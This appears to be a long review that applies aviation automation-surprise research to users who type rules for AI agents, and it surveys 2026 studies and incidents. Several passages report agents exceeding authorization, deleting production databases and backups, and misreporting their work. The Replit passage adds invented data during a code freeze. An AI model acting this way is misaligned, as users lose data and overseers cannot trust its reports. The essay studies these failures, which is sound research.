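Most users of agents learn in the same way. They type a rule, the agent follows it, and all the feedback they get is consistent with having changed a setting. Testing whether they had changed one would take a deliberate effort, such as inviting the agent to break the rule on a folder of copies, and even then the agent would probably follow the rule.

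There is some evidence that users stop checking an AI's work after early success. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without careful evaluation. One said they examined the system's work at first, but "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others described approving commands without examining them.

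We can't tell from the interviews what these people thought had made the AI behave. A user might conclude that the agent is naturally obedient, like a good employee, and never think about settings. The second half of the prediction, that users rarely test a rule, is therefore better supported than the first. The cockpit studies also don't specify how many successes count as "a few".

A researcher could ask users whether a rule they typed today will still apply in a new session tomorrow, or how many of its next hundred deletions the agent will ask about first. The prediction is wrong if most users expect lapses, or if they commonly look up the permission setting without being asked to. Asking before anything goes wrong is essential. Woods and Cook review experiments in which people who learned how an event turned out misremembered what they had known earlier. Someone who has just lost files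 may sincerely report a belief about settings that she never held, or deny one that she did.

### 2. Users do not notice when a rule stops working, because nothing displays its status

Pilots tend to discover a wrong mode from what the aircraft does, even though cockpits label their modes, and a user who has typed a rule for an AI agent has no label to check.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed a survey in which 200 airline pilots described the last time the automation had surprised them. Of the 176 who reported how they found out, 89 per cent had noticed the surprise themselves, an alerting system had warned 7 per cent, and the other pilot had told 5 per cent. The survey could count only surprises that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed.

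Poor feedback also delays the discovery. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005) traced how pilots in a simulator coped with disturbances to their flight path, and found that aspects of the feedback delayed detection, which made the disturbances more severe. Bainbridge had described one way this happens in an industrial plant, where an automatic controller corrects for the effects of a fault and so hides it until the process is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

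By contrast, an agent that has lost a rule keeps working, and its messages stay polite. It may still ask before some deletions because the model judges them risky. If the user sees fewer questions than before, the agent may have had nothing to ask about.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people notice an agent's silent failures, though these were code defects rather than broken rules. In their main experiment, 36 people who knew some Python each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, a fault made the code fail the supplied checks, and a comment explained the problem. On the remaining two, the code passed the checks but silently violated one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

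Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome, participants handed in 43 with the defect unresolved. On 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed, they readily recognised the fault. Participants could have found the silent defects by reading or testing the code, but a user whose rule has gone has nothing comparable to inspect in the chat, so the experiment probably understates the difficulty such users face.

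The causal claim in the prediction is more doubtful. Nine pilots in the 747 study looked at the label and still did nothing, so a status display for typed rules might not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

A researcher could test the prediction by interrupting long sessions and asking users whether their rule is still in force. If users whose rule is no longer in force answer "no" much more often than users whose rule still is, they are noticing some cue that this account leaves out.

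### 3. Failures cluster at unseen transitions

The prediction applies to long sessions, new sessions and moves from test data to real data, as does a remark Woods and Sarter heard from pilots: "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

The first two are easy to explain because compaction and the fresh context window can remove a typed rule. The human factors research adds only the expectation that users will carry on as if nothing had changed.

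When a user moves an agent from a trial folder to a real one, the harness stays the same, but the amount of data changes, which may bring on compaction. The number of deletions the task seems to call for and the consequences of a mistake also change. Woods and Sarter list several factors that turn a small problem into a serious one, including unusual circumstances that do not match the crew's training. A trial inbox is the only training most users get, and it may be a poor match for the real one.

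Woods and Sarter call these "going sour" accidents. A minor event starts a situation that is in principle recoverable, but a series of small misjudgements makes it worse. The misunderstandings behind such accidents are fairly ordinary and usually harmless. De Boer and Hurts estimate in *Automation surprise*, another paper on the Dutch survey, that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year. De Boer and Dekker report that 90 per cent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state and that only one pilot reported damage. They expect each pilot to have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years, or roughly one surprise in nine.

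If agents are similar, most lost rules will do no harm, because the agent will have nothing to delete or will ask first anyway. The reported cases will tend to involve a long session, real data, a task that suggests deletion and a user who is doing something else. That combination would appear in incident reports even if transitions were no more dangerous than the rest of the session, because a long session offers more chances to break a rule.

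The fair test compares the rate of unapproved actions per opportunity just before and just after a transition. If the two rates are about the same, the prediction that failures cluster after transitions does not hold. McMillan found that compliance declined within sessions. If most rule-breaking follows that pattern, failures will build up gradually instead of clustering.

### 4. Surprised users repeat the instruction more forcefully before they check settings or cut off access

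People who are surprised know that something is wrong but not what it is. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, call the next step re-framing, in which a person tries to fill the gap between what they expected and what they observed. The pilots they studied had trouble noticing subtle cues and working out an appropriate action while managing several goals in little time. In De Boer and Dekker's account of this model, people ignore evidence that conflicts with their existing idea until the mismatch becomes too large.

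Nikolic and Sarter similarly observed that pilots in the simulator completed the flight successfully but seldom tried to diagnose a disturbance, partly because they did not know enough about the system and partly because they had no time.

Checking a permission setting is a form of diagnosis, because the user must first suspect that the typed rule was never a setting. The first unapproved deletion has a simpler explanation, that the agent misunderstood or wasn't paying attention. The natural response is to repeat the instruction more clearly or in capitals, especially since the chat box is already open. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle", by which trouble demands more of people's attention when they have the least to spare. Few people will look up a command or a settings file for the first time while an agent is deleting their mail.

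The closest case in the accident record to a user repeating a command is Nagoya, where the first officer kept pushing the control wheel on the captain's instructions while the autopilot trimmed against him. One accident is weak evidence, and none of the studies of surprise counted how often operators repeated a command.

Pilots' ordinary practice also suggests the opposite. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off." If agent users had an equally familiar way to disconnect, they might use it first. Summer Yue's three messages in three minutes fit the prediction exactly, but they cannot confirm it because it was partly based on them.

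Researchers could test this prediction with session logs. It fails if users usually respond to an unapproved action by first interrupting the run, revoking access or opening the settings. Researchers would have to count restated rules separately from real stop commands, such as OpenClaw's bare "stop".

### 5. Expertise does not remove the error

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and the related problem of automation bias, which is relying on a decision aid instead of looking for information and weighing it. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the aid did not flag and to act on wrong advice. The review concludes that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias in individuals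 or teams.

Neither problem is the same as believing in a setting that does not exist, so the review is indirect support. It is relevant to agents because an expert who knows that a chat message is only text can still neglect to check whether the agent is following it. Bainbridge offers a reason why that knowledge may not help in the moment. People more readily remember what they use often, and they find it hard to apply facts learned in a classroom without practice. A user who read about compaction once, and has never lost a rule to it, is in much the same position.

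The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that whether expertise helps depends on the kind of expertise. Participants who rated themselves advanced in Python resolved 57 per cent of the silent defects, compared with 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 17 per cent for beginners. Experience with AI agents was not detectably related to success, and people who often delegated long tasks to an agent were no more thorough than people who rarely did.

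There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the differences between the groups are uncertain. Still, the pattern makes sense, because knowing Python helps people spot errors in Python code, while people with long experience of agents have mostly seen them do acceptable work. Knowing Python would not help them tell whether a rule about deletions had survived compaction. That takes knowledge of the harness, which the experiment did not measure.

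The findings predict that experts will still make the error, but it may do them less harm. Woods and Sarter attribute the small number of bad outcomes from clumsy cockpit automation to the skill of the people using it. Pilots and airlines develop workarounds, pass on warnings and restrict the use of features they do not trust. A programmer who keeps backups and gives the agent a password with limited access is taking the same kind of precaution.

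This prediction would be wrong if people who can explain the difference between a stated rule and an enforced setting almost never relied on a stated rule to protect something they could not replace. A researcher could test this by asking users to explain the difference and then checking which settings they have in force.

### 6. The more reliably agents comply, the less closely users watch, so the remaining failures are caught later

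*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports experiments in which forty people spent four 30-minute sessions on a PC-based flight simulation. They steered by hand to track a target and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

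After about 20 minutes under automation, participants using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using one whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

The experiment compared steady performance with changing performance, and the steady group included a routine that was consistently poor. It therefore doesn't support the common reading that people watch good automation less closely than bad automation. It supports the prediction only if we also assume that an agent that nearly always complies will look steady to its user, which seems safe.

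The condition about other tasks is easy to meet, since people use agents so they can do something else while the agent works. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent ran in the background.

Bainbridge had made the same argument about process plants ten years before the experiment. She argued that operators will not monitor automation effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also thought the job was partly impossible, because when a computer decides faster than a person and on more criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. An agent that issues a dozen commands a minute puts its user in that position,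 even though each command would be easy to check alone.

In the coding experiment, a visible failure seemed to revive participants' scrutiny only for a short time, as the interviews also suggested. When a silent defect came in the task straight after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants resolved about 40 per cent of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after a visible failure.

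De Boer and Dekker's survey is the main evidence against this line of reasoning. They compared the re-framing model with one proposed by Parasuraman and Manzey, in which a long run without contrary evidence makes people careless and even a single failure may reduce their trust considerably. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent reported no change in their trust afterwards, and only 9 per cent rated their loss of trust in the upper half of the scale. Few pilots blamed excessive trust, and most blamed a system malfunction. Because aircraft systems rarely malfunction, De Boer and Dekker interpret this as a sign that the pilots did not understand the system. They concluded that pilots are surprised more because they lack knowledge than because they trust the system too much.

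The survey weakens the claim that trust is the mechanism more than it weakens the claim about watching. De Boer and Dekker report that 12 per cent named too much trust or complacency, but that figure is 38 of the 315 causes the pilots gave. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21 per cent. People also have trouble reporting their own complacency. One of the AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Dekker had also criticised the concept of complacency since 2004, so he already had a view on the question.

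It can be reasonable to watch a reliable agent less closely. Whether this leads to more harm depends on how much later the user notices a mistake. As an invented example, suppose an agent breaks a rule once in 100 opportunities, and its watchful user stops it after losing two files. Over 1,000 opportunities, the user loses about 20 files. A better agent breaks the rule once in 1,000 opportunities, but its user has stopped watching and notices only after losing 50 files. The second user's expected loss is two and a half times as large, even though the agent breaks the rule a tenth as often. If the second user noticed after ten files, the expected loss would be half the first user's.

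The effect may be weaker when the stakes are high. People in the interviews said they checked important work more carefully than trivial work, so users might keep watching an agent that handles their only copy of something. The prediction is wrong if, as agents become more compliant, users take the same time or less to discover that a rule was broken.

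## Do users take stated rules for settings?

Two of the six predictions depend on what users believe. Prediction 1 was that users infer a lasting setting from a few obeyed instructions and rarely test it, and Prediction 5 was that expertise does not remove the error. No published study appears to have asked people whether software enforces the rules they type, which would be the obvious test. Researchers have instead asked people how well they understand agents, watched newcomers use them, and examined the rules that developers write. This evidence suggests that experienced developers mostly expect agents to break rules at times, but it provides much less information about other users.

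### What practitioners say they understand

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the agents they use and then ran a survey with 115 valid responses. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood what agents do only partly or not at all. The survey respondents were much more confident, with 73.0 per cent claiming full understanding, 24.3 per cent partial understanding, and one person none.

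Part of the gap probably comes from the difference in method, since the survey respondents ticked a box while the interviewees had to talk about the subject for half an hour or more. Salerno and colleagues also point out that people usually overestimate their own understanding.

However, 62.6 per cent of the respondents also doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 of the 115 must have both claimed full understanding and expressed this doubt. The two answers are compatible if "understanding" means being able to follow the agent's work afterwards. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me and only observable things."

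That kind of understanding helps little with a typed rule. In the survey, 73.9 per cent said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, but finding no deleted files does not show whether a setting is in force.

Of the respondents who answered the permission questions, 50.5 per cent said they set limits before the agent starts. That answer covered guardrails set up through "configuration or skills". Skills are written instructions that an agent loads when they seem relevant, so the figure combines enforced settings with stated rules and does not show how many people use enforced settings. One interviewee described directories the agent could not touch and commands it could not use, but it is unclear from the quoted remark what stopped the agent.

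Another interviewee had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and had refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had ignored instructions and worked around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that an agent can respond to a refusal by finding another way to do the task, without bypassing any permission. If that happened here, each refusal blocked one request, while the interviewee expected the refusals to rule out the whole approach. This is the study's clearest example of someone expecting an answer to apply more broadly than it did, but it is one person's recollection.

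### What newcomers expect

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), 31 people who had never used an AI agent thought aloud while trying two commercial ones, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. The researchers concluded that users built their mental models "reactively from outcomes" because the interfaces gave them few clear cues in advance. One participant thought they had to supply source material for the slides until the agent did the research itself. Others first treated the agent as a rigid tool but came to see it more as an assistant.

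Some participants drew the wrong conclusions from their experience with Operator. When it asked them to "take over" so that they could sign in to a website, some thought it was telling them to make the slides themselves. Another wondered whether hiding the progress log would make the agent work faster. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that anything had failed.

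This supports the mechanism behind Prediction 1, that people infer how an agent works from what it has done. But it does not test the prediction, because none of the tasks called for a standing rule and the sessions lasted only an hour.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) came closer to the ask-first case. In the study, 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue used, which none of them had used before. When they asked it to draft and send an email to a professor, it sent the email without showing a preview. All 20 students commented on this, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. On a five-point scale for wanting the agent to ask before acting, the email task averaged 4.65, while the other four tasks averaged between 2.40 and 2.85.

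The students generally thought the email was adequate. Pochampally and colleagues call their reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorization. They distinguish this from automation surprise, in which an operator is confused about what the automation did or why.

The distinction is less clear than they suggest. The task description included sending the email, so the agent had done what it was told. One student admitted to having asked for this but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". This was a mistaken belief about the agent's mode if the student had expected a confirmation step before the agent sent the email, but regret if the wish for one came only afterwards. The students gave their ratings after the task, so the data cannot show which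 it was. In the scheduling task, eight of the 20 were also surprised to find that the agent had saved a file, which is an ordinary automation surprise.

Some people may therefore expect an agent to ask before acting even if they have never typed a rule. Email programs show a draft before sending it, and a student could easily assume that an agent would too. Prediction 1 would then be too narrow, because it attributes the belief to instructions the agent has obeyed.

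### Rules that a setting could have enforced

Many developers publish the rules they write for agents, so they leave more evidence than other users. Yan (2026) examined 481 public copies of CLAUDE.md, the instruction file that Claude Code reads, and asked how many of the security rules in them Claude Code could have enforced (*When "Do Not" Is Not deny*).

A program first extracted the 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not". A language model then judged 870 of them to be security rules, meaning that breaking them could cause a security or privacy harm. It checked whether a documented Claude Code control could apply each rule without extra code, and found a match for 144 (16.6 per cent). The control was a deny rule for 99 of these and an ask rule for 33.

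Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 candidates and found that the model had accepted too many matches. It often counted controls that could block the command but could not express the conditions in the written rule. For a strict match, the control had to cover the action, its target, any condition and whoever had to approve it. By this standard, only 4.4 per cent of the rules had a match, or about 38 of the 870. Yan gives a range of about 4 to 16 per cent, depending on what counts as the same rule.

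A single deny rule can enforce "do not run rails credentials", because that instruction names a command. No built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because permission rules match commands and file paths and do not check a commit's contents. A permission rule also cannot enforce an instruction that only the user may merge code into the main branch, because it cannot distinguish the allowed merges from the forbidden ones.

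People who write rules cannot tell from the wording which ones have a matching control. According to the model's labels, 23 per cent of the rules that used "never" had one, compared with 19 per cent of those that used "do not". Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because the developer writes a rule and gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce it.

The method missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of files that a practitioner read in full. Most of the rules came from recent, little-known projects, so those in large, established projects may differ.

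More importantly for Prediction 1, Yan did not ask the developers who wrote the instruction files what they believed or check which controls they had switched on. Someone who wrote "do not run rails credentials" might also have a deny rule in place and have added the sentence to save the agent a pointless attempt. Researchers could partly check this by looking for matching permission rules in settings files published alongside the instruction files, but they would miss settings that developers kept on their own computers.

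### What authors of rules expect

Researchers often describe instruction files in the language of settings. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) describes them as the main way developers "configure" agents. Santos, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents*, call the 328 CLAUDE.md files they studied "configuration files", although the most common subject was software architecture, which appeared in 72.6 per cent of them. But a census of such files, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), found rules about the agent's own behaviour in 79.3 per cent of repositories. The word "configure" could encourage users to think of these rules as settings, but it is weak evidence that they do.

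Developers are more guarded, because those who write rules in response to errors know that agents misbehave. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 people who write rules for AI coding tools. Of the 99, 77 said they change their rules to correct the AI's errors, 48 said they add rules only when it makes a mistake, and 18 said that the AI often ignores the rules or that the rules have unwanted side effects.

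Users may still trust the next rule too much. Someone who thinks the agent went wrong because no rule covered the case will write one and consider the problem solved. In the project histories that Cai and colleagues analysed, 22 of the 32 changes that corrected an AI error added a new rule instead of revising or deleting an old one. The wording of these rule files is also weak evidence of what users believe, because 71 of the 99 respondents said they had an AI generate rules and then refined them.

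One respondent included a special form of address in the rules to detect when the context window had lost instructions. If the agent stopped using the title, it had probably lost the other rules too. This works like a homemade mode annunciation, and it shows that at least one user understood compaction well enough to build one.

*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether developers expect agents to follow their rules. It describes an add-on that attaches a developer's rules to each step of a coding agent's plan and makes the agent submit proof that it has followed them. Twelve expert users tried the add-on on two tasks each. Nine were initially sceptical that coding agents would follow their rules, and the other three already trusted agents. In earlier interviews with ten programmers, the researchers found that developers believed rules files helped in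 general but could not tell which rules were working.

Prediction 1 fails if most users expect lapses, and nine of these twelve did. This is the best available evidence against the prediction for experienced developers, but the group was small and the researchers recruited it by word of mouth. Also, a user who expects an agent to break rules about code may still not know that no software enforces a rule about deletions.

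After the first task, some participants became less sceptical and stopped requiring proof for rules they had already seen the agent follow. One said she would stop enforcing a rule once it had passed, provided she could see its history. This is consistent with how confidence grows under Prediction 1. But a good record on one rule is weak evidence that the agent will follow others, since *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found a sharp split between instructions that agents followed consistently and instructions they never followed.

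The agent itself supplied the proof that reassured these users. ZORO gives the agent a text file with instructions to submit evidence, and a command-line program will not mark a step complete until it does. Ma and colleagues warn that the evidence is no guarantee and that developers who trust it too much risk false confidence. Yet one participant said that with such proof "you don't have to look inside the codebase and check each output". Even experts who initially doubt an agent may relax when a screen shows that it has followed a rule.

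### Convenience as the rival explanation

Perhaps most people who write rules in plain language know that the rules are only requests. They may write rules this way because a sentence is quicker to write than a permission rule, or because no control does what they want. On this view, a user who types "ask me before you delete anything" understands that the agent might delete something without asking, and accepts that risk.

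There is good evidence that the available controls fit users' needs poorly. By Yan's strict standard, more than 95 per cent of the security rules had no exact built-in equivalent. Among the practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1 per cent wanted finer-grained controls. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, reports that commercial agents tend to offer review by an AI as the only alternative to constant permission requests. A user who wants neither may write an instruction instead. People also write rules files for convenience. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 57 of the 99 said that rules save them from typing the same context repeatedly, even if the code is not much better.

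Convenience explains why people type rules but not what they expect the rules to do, since someone can type a rule because it is quick and still overestimate its effect. The explanation also fits the students badly, because they had not chosen a typed rule over a setting, and at least one of them thought a guardrail should have existed anyway.

It is also weaker for rules that a simple control could enforce. A developer can block a named command with one deny rule, but would have to know that deny rules exist and learn to write one. If effort is the main obstacle, people should readily use an enforced setting that is as easy as typing a sentence.

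An experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, offers some support. The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things, and the system applied their choices. Given these plain-language settings, they mostly wanted the agent to ask first, picking "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The experiment does not show whether they would have preferred the settings to a typed instruction, because no group could type one.

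Current evidence suggests that experienced developers more likely state rules because it is convenient than because they mistake them for settings. They report broken rules, many of them doubt that agents will comply, and the built-in controls usually don't match what they want to say. Nobody has comparable evidence for people who use agents to manage their mail or calendars.

If developers knowingly rely on text instructions, Prediction 5 needs a qualification, because an expert who loses files that way has trusted the agent too much but is not confused about the mode. Testing the prediction would require recording both a person's explanation and the settings that person had switched on, which none of these studies did.

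### The experiment that is missing

The experiment in *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) is a useful template. In it, 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants used one to write a cover letter. Half first watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it worked. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions.

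The participants who had learned how the assistant worked understood it better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suggest that understanding the system may have made these participants trust it too much. This fits Prediction 5, though a writing assistant is not an agent and the participants were not experts. The result is also uncertain, because a pilot with eight people found the opposite. In the pilot, 11 per cent of the suggestions the better-informed group accepted contained errors, compared with 22 per cent for the other group.

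A similar experiment could test beliefs about typed rules. Participants would give an agent a folder to tidy. One group would type "do not delete anything until I approve", and the other would switch on an approval setting. In both groups the agent would ask before each of its first ten deletions. The researchers would then put four questions to every participant before anything went wrong:

1. Of the next 100 deletions, how many will the agent ask about first?
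2. If you start a new session tomorrow, will it still ask?
3. The next folder contains a file that is worth a cash bonus to you. Do you want to change any settings first?
4. What would stop the agent from deleting a file without asking?

The question about the mechanism has to come last, because it hints that a typed rule and a setting might differ. For the third question, the researchers would offer the typed-rule group a one-click approval setting. The explanations predict different answers from that group.

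| What the user believes | Next 100 deletions | New session | One-click setting | What would stop a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule changed a setting | Asks about all of them | Still asks | Sees no need for it | The software |
| The agent agreed to the rule, as an employee would | Asks about nearly all | Still asks | Sees little need for it | The agent's promise |
| The rule is text, and the model reliably follows it | Asks about nearly all | May not ask | May decline it | The model following the text |
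| The rule is text, and was quicker to write than a setting | Misses some | May not ask | Accepts it | Nothing for certain |

Comparing the two groups would show whether seeing the agent obey a few instructions gives users as much confidence as a real setting does. If the typed-rule group expected the agent to ask as often as the settings group did, and to keep asking the next day, that would strongly support Prediction 1. To measure the effect of effort, the researchers could make some participants edit a settings file instead of clicking once. If many accepted the one-click setting but few edited the file, effort would explain much of the reliance on typed rules.

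The experiment would need both newcomers and experienced developers, because existing evidence suggests their expectations differ. It would also need more people than most of these studies had. To tell apart a group in which 30 per cent of users hold a belief and one in which 50 per cent do, it would need about 93 people per group, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

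## How often do agents break stated rules, and who notices?

A wrong belief about a typed rule does the user no harm until the agent breaks the rule. It is hard to say how often that happens because researchers have counted different things, including test runs, coding sessions, complaints on Reddit and incidents in the news, and percentages of these are not interchangeable.

### Tests that leave the forbidden action possible

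Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a benchmark called AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user authorized. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and the specific actions that would exceed the user's authorization. In one task, a user wants to know why some code will not compile and lets the agent consult a forum, but does not authorize it to post from the user's account. In the run they describe, the agent published the user's sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

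The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. They ran each task on four models in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning settings, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting. More reasoning made almost no difference, as the rate was 19.3 per cent at the low setting and 19.1 per cent at the high one. The harness made a difference for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, exceeded its authorization in about 14 per cent of runs in two harnesses and 18.9 per cent in the third.

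These rates do not apply to everyday use. The sandbox leaves the forbidden action possible because the researchers wanted to see whether an agent that can delete a file will refrain from doing so. All the tasks are also based on cases that went wrong, and each puts some pressure on the agent, for example through a message from another person or a note left in a file. Ordinary pressures like these caused more overstepping than planted malicious instructions did (23.5 per cent against 17.6 per cent in matched tasks). The rates could also understate overstepping, because the graders looked only for actions listed in advance and would have missed any other kind.

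The benchmark also tests implied limits, which differ slightly from stated rules. In the forum task, the user doesn't have to say "do not post" because the request implies it. A typed "ask me before you delete anything" is more explicit, so agents might obey it more often.

In 31.8 per cent of runs, the agent asked the simulated user something before finishing the task. It overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs, compared with 21.6 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but asking may not be what prevented overstepping, since some tasks may make the limit easier to see. A user who gets a question may take it as a sign that the agent is in an ask-first mode, yet the agent still did something unauthorized in about one in seven of the runs in which it asked.

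### Rates from ordinary coding work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public. A language model searched each log for episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed claims that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

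The most common problem, found in 38.33 per cent of the episodes, was that the agent violated an explicit constraint. In 22.58 per cent it misreported its own work, for instance by claiming that a feature was finished when it failed at the next try. An episode could fall into both groups. Some violations were small, and some were the opposite of Summer Yue's problem, because agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to.

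Both figures are shares of the failures that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat, so they leave out broken rules that nobody saw and ones that a developer repaired without comment. The first share amounts to about 6,180 episodes. If each occurred in a different session, roughly 30 per cent of sessions contained detected violations. The proportion is probably lower, because some sessions are likely to have had several.

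Tang and colleagues judged that in 90.50 per cent of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation.

The best source for a rate that does not depend on complaints is Meta. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran language-model classifiers over about 42,800 agent runs from five weeks of normal work by Meta's engineers. The agent failed to follow instructions in 15.95 per cent of runs and made changes that nobody had requested in 6.62 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 18.69 per cent of runs, compared with 13.19 per cent for the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

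The 15.95 per cent is the closest figure to an everyday rate, but it probably overstates how often agents break rules like Yue's. The category covers any departure from what the user wanted, including leaving out a detail or explaining too much. The researchers also accepted classifiers that were right in as few as 80 per cent of the runs they flagged, and both models are now old.

### Complaints and published incidents

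Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and found 6,623 accounts of failures in 4,367 of them. The agent ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0 per cent of the accounts and departed from an expected or agreed course in 11.5 per cent.

A further 52 accounts, under 1 per cent, described an agent stepping outside the role its user had given it. One of these users, in the researchers' paraphrase, wanted the agent "to stay in an advisory role" and recommend changes to a document, but it began rewriting sections. An advisory role is much like a mode, and plan mode is roughly the equivalent setting. It is unclear whether this user had switched on a setting or had only described the role in words. If the agent had only given advice until then, the user might not have known the difference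 either.

The two studies' trends seem to conflict, but they can both be true because each is a share of a changing total. Mittal and colleagues found that the group of failures containing ignored instructions fell from 31.43 to 20.65 per cent of the accounts over the period, while Tang and colleagues found that violated constraints made up a growing share of the episodes in coding logs. Tang and colleagues also found that developers objected less often per message over time, so violations could have fallen even as their share of episodes grew.

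Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 published incidents into twelve kinds of failure, allowing more than one per incident. In 81 incidents, users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the system. In 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 42, including the one involving Yue's inbox, someone saw the problem and tried to stop it or hand it over to a human, but did not regain control. Wang and colleagues call a typed prohibition "a request the agent weighs against others".

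These counts are the least suitable for estimating a rate, because an agent that deletes a company's database is more likely to make the news than one that deletes an unimportant log file. The collection also covers much more than agents that use tools. In 453 of the incidents, the user was involved at each step, as in an ordinary chatbot conversation. The collection is more useful for showing how little time a user may have to intervene. In 60 incidents the failure was visible but there was no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those the system was working largely by itself. In one, a coding agent in Cursor deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds.

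| Source | What the total consists of | Share with a broken instruction or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Test runs designed to tempt the agent | 19.2% went beyond authorization |
| Nanda and colleagues | Runs from engineers' normal work at Meta | 15.95% did not follow instructions |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes to which a developer objected | 38.33% violated a constraint |
| Mittal and colleagues | Failures that users described on Reddit | 13.0% ignored an instruction |
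| Wang and colleagues | Published incidents | 11.7% left users without enough control |

### The Replit database

Before Yue's, the best-known case of an agent breaking a stated rule happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a University of Alicante blog, he spent nine days having the agent build an app around a database of business contacts. The app and the database were both on Replit.

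Warning signs appeared in the first eight days. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* mentions unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data, and that Lemkin had started calling the agent "Replie". He was still fairly positive about it at the end of the eighth day.

Lemkin had also given the agent rules. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he told it not to change any code without permission. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) quotes a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. Development teams can enforce a freeze by locking the code, but Lemkin declared his by telling the agent, so it was a stated rule.

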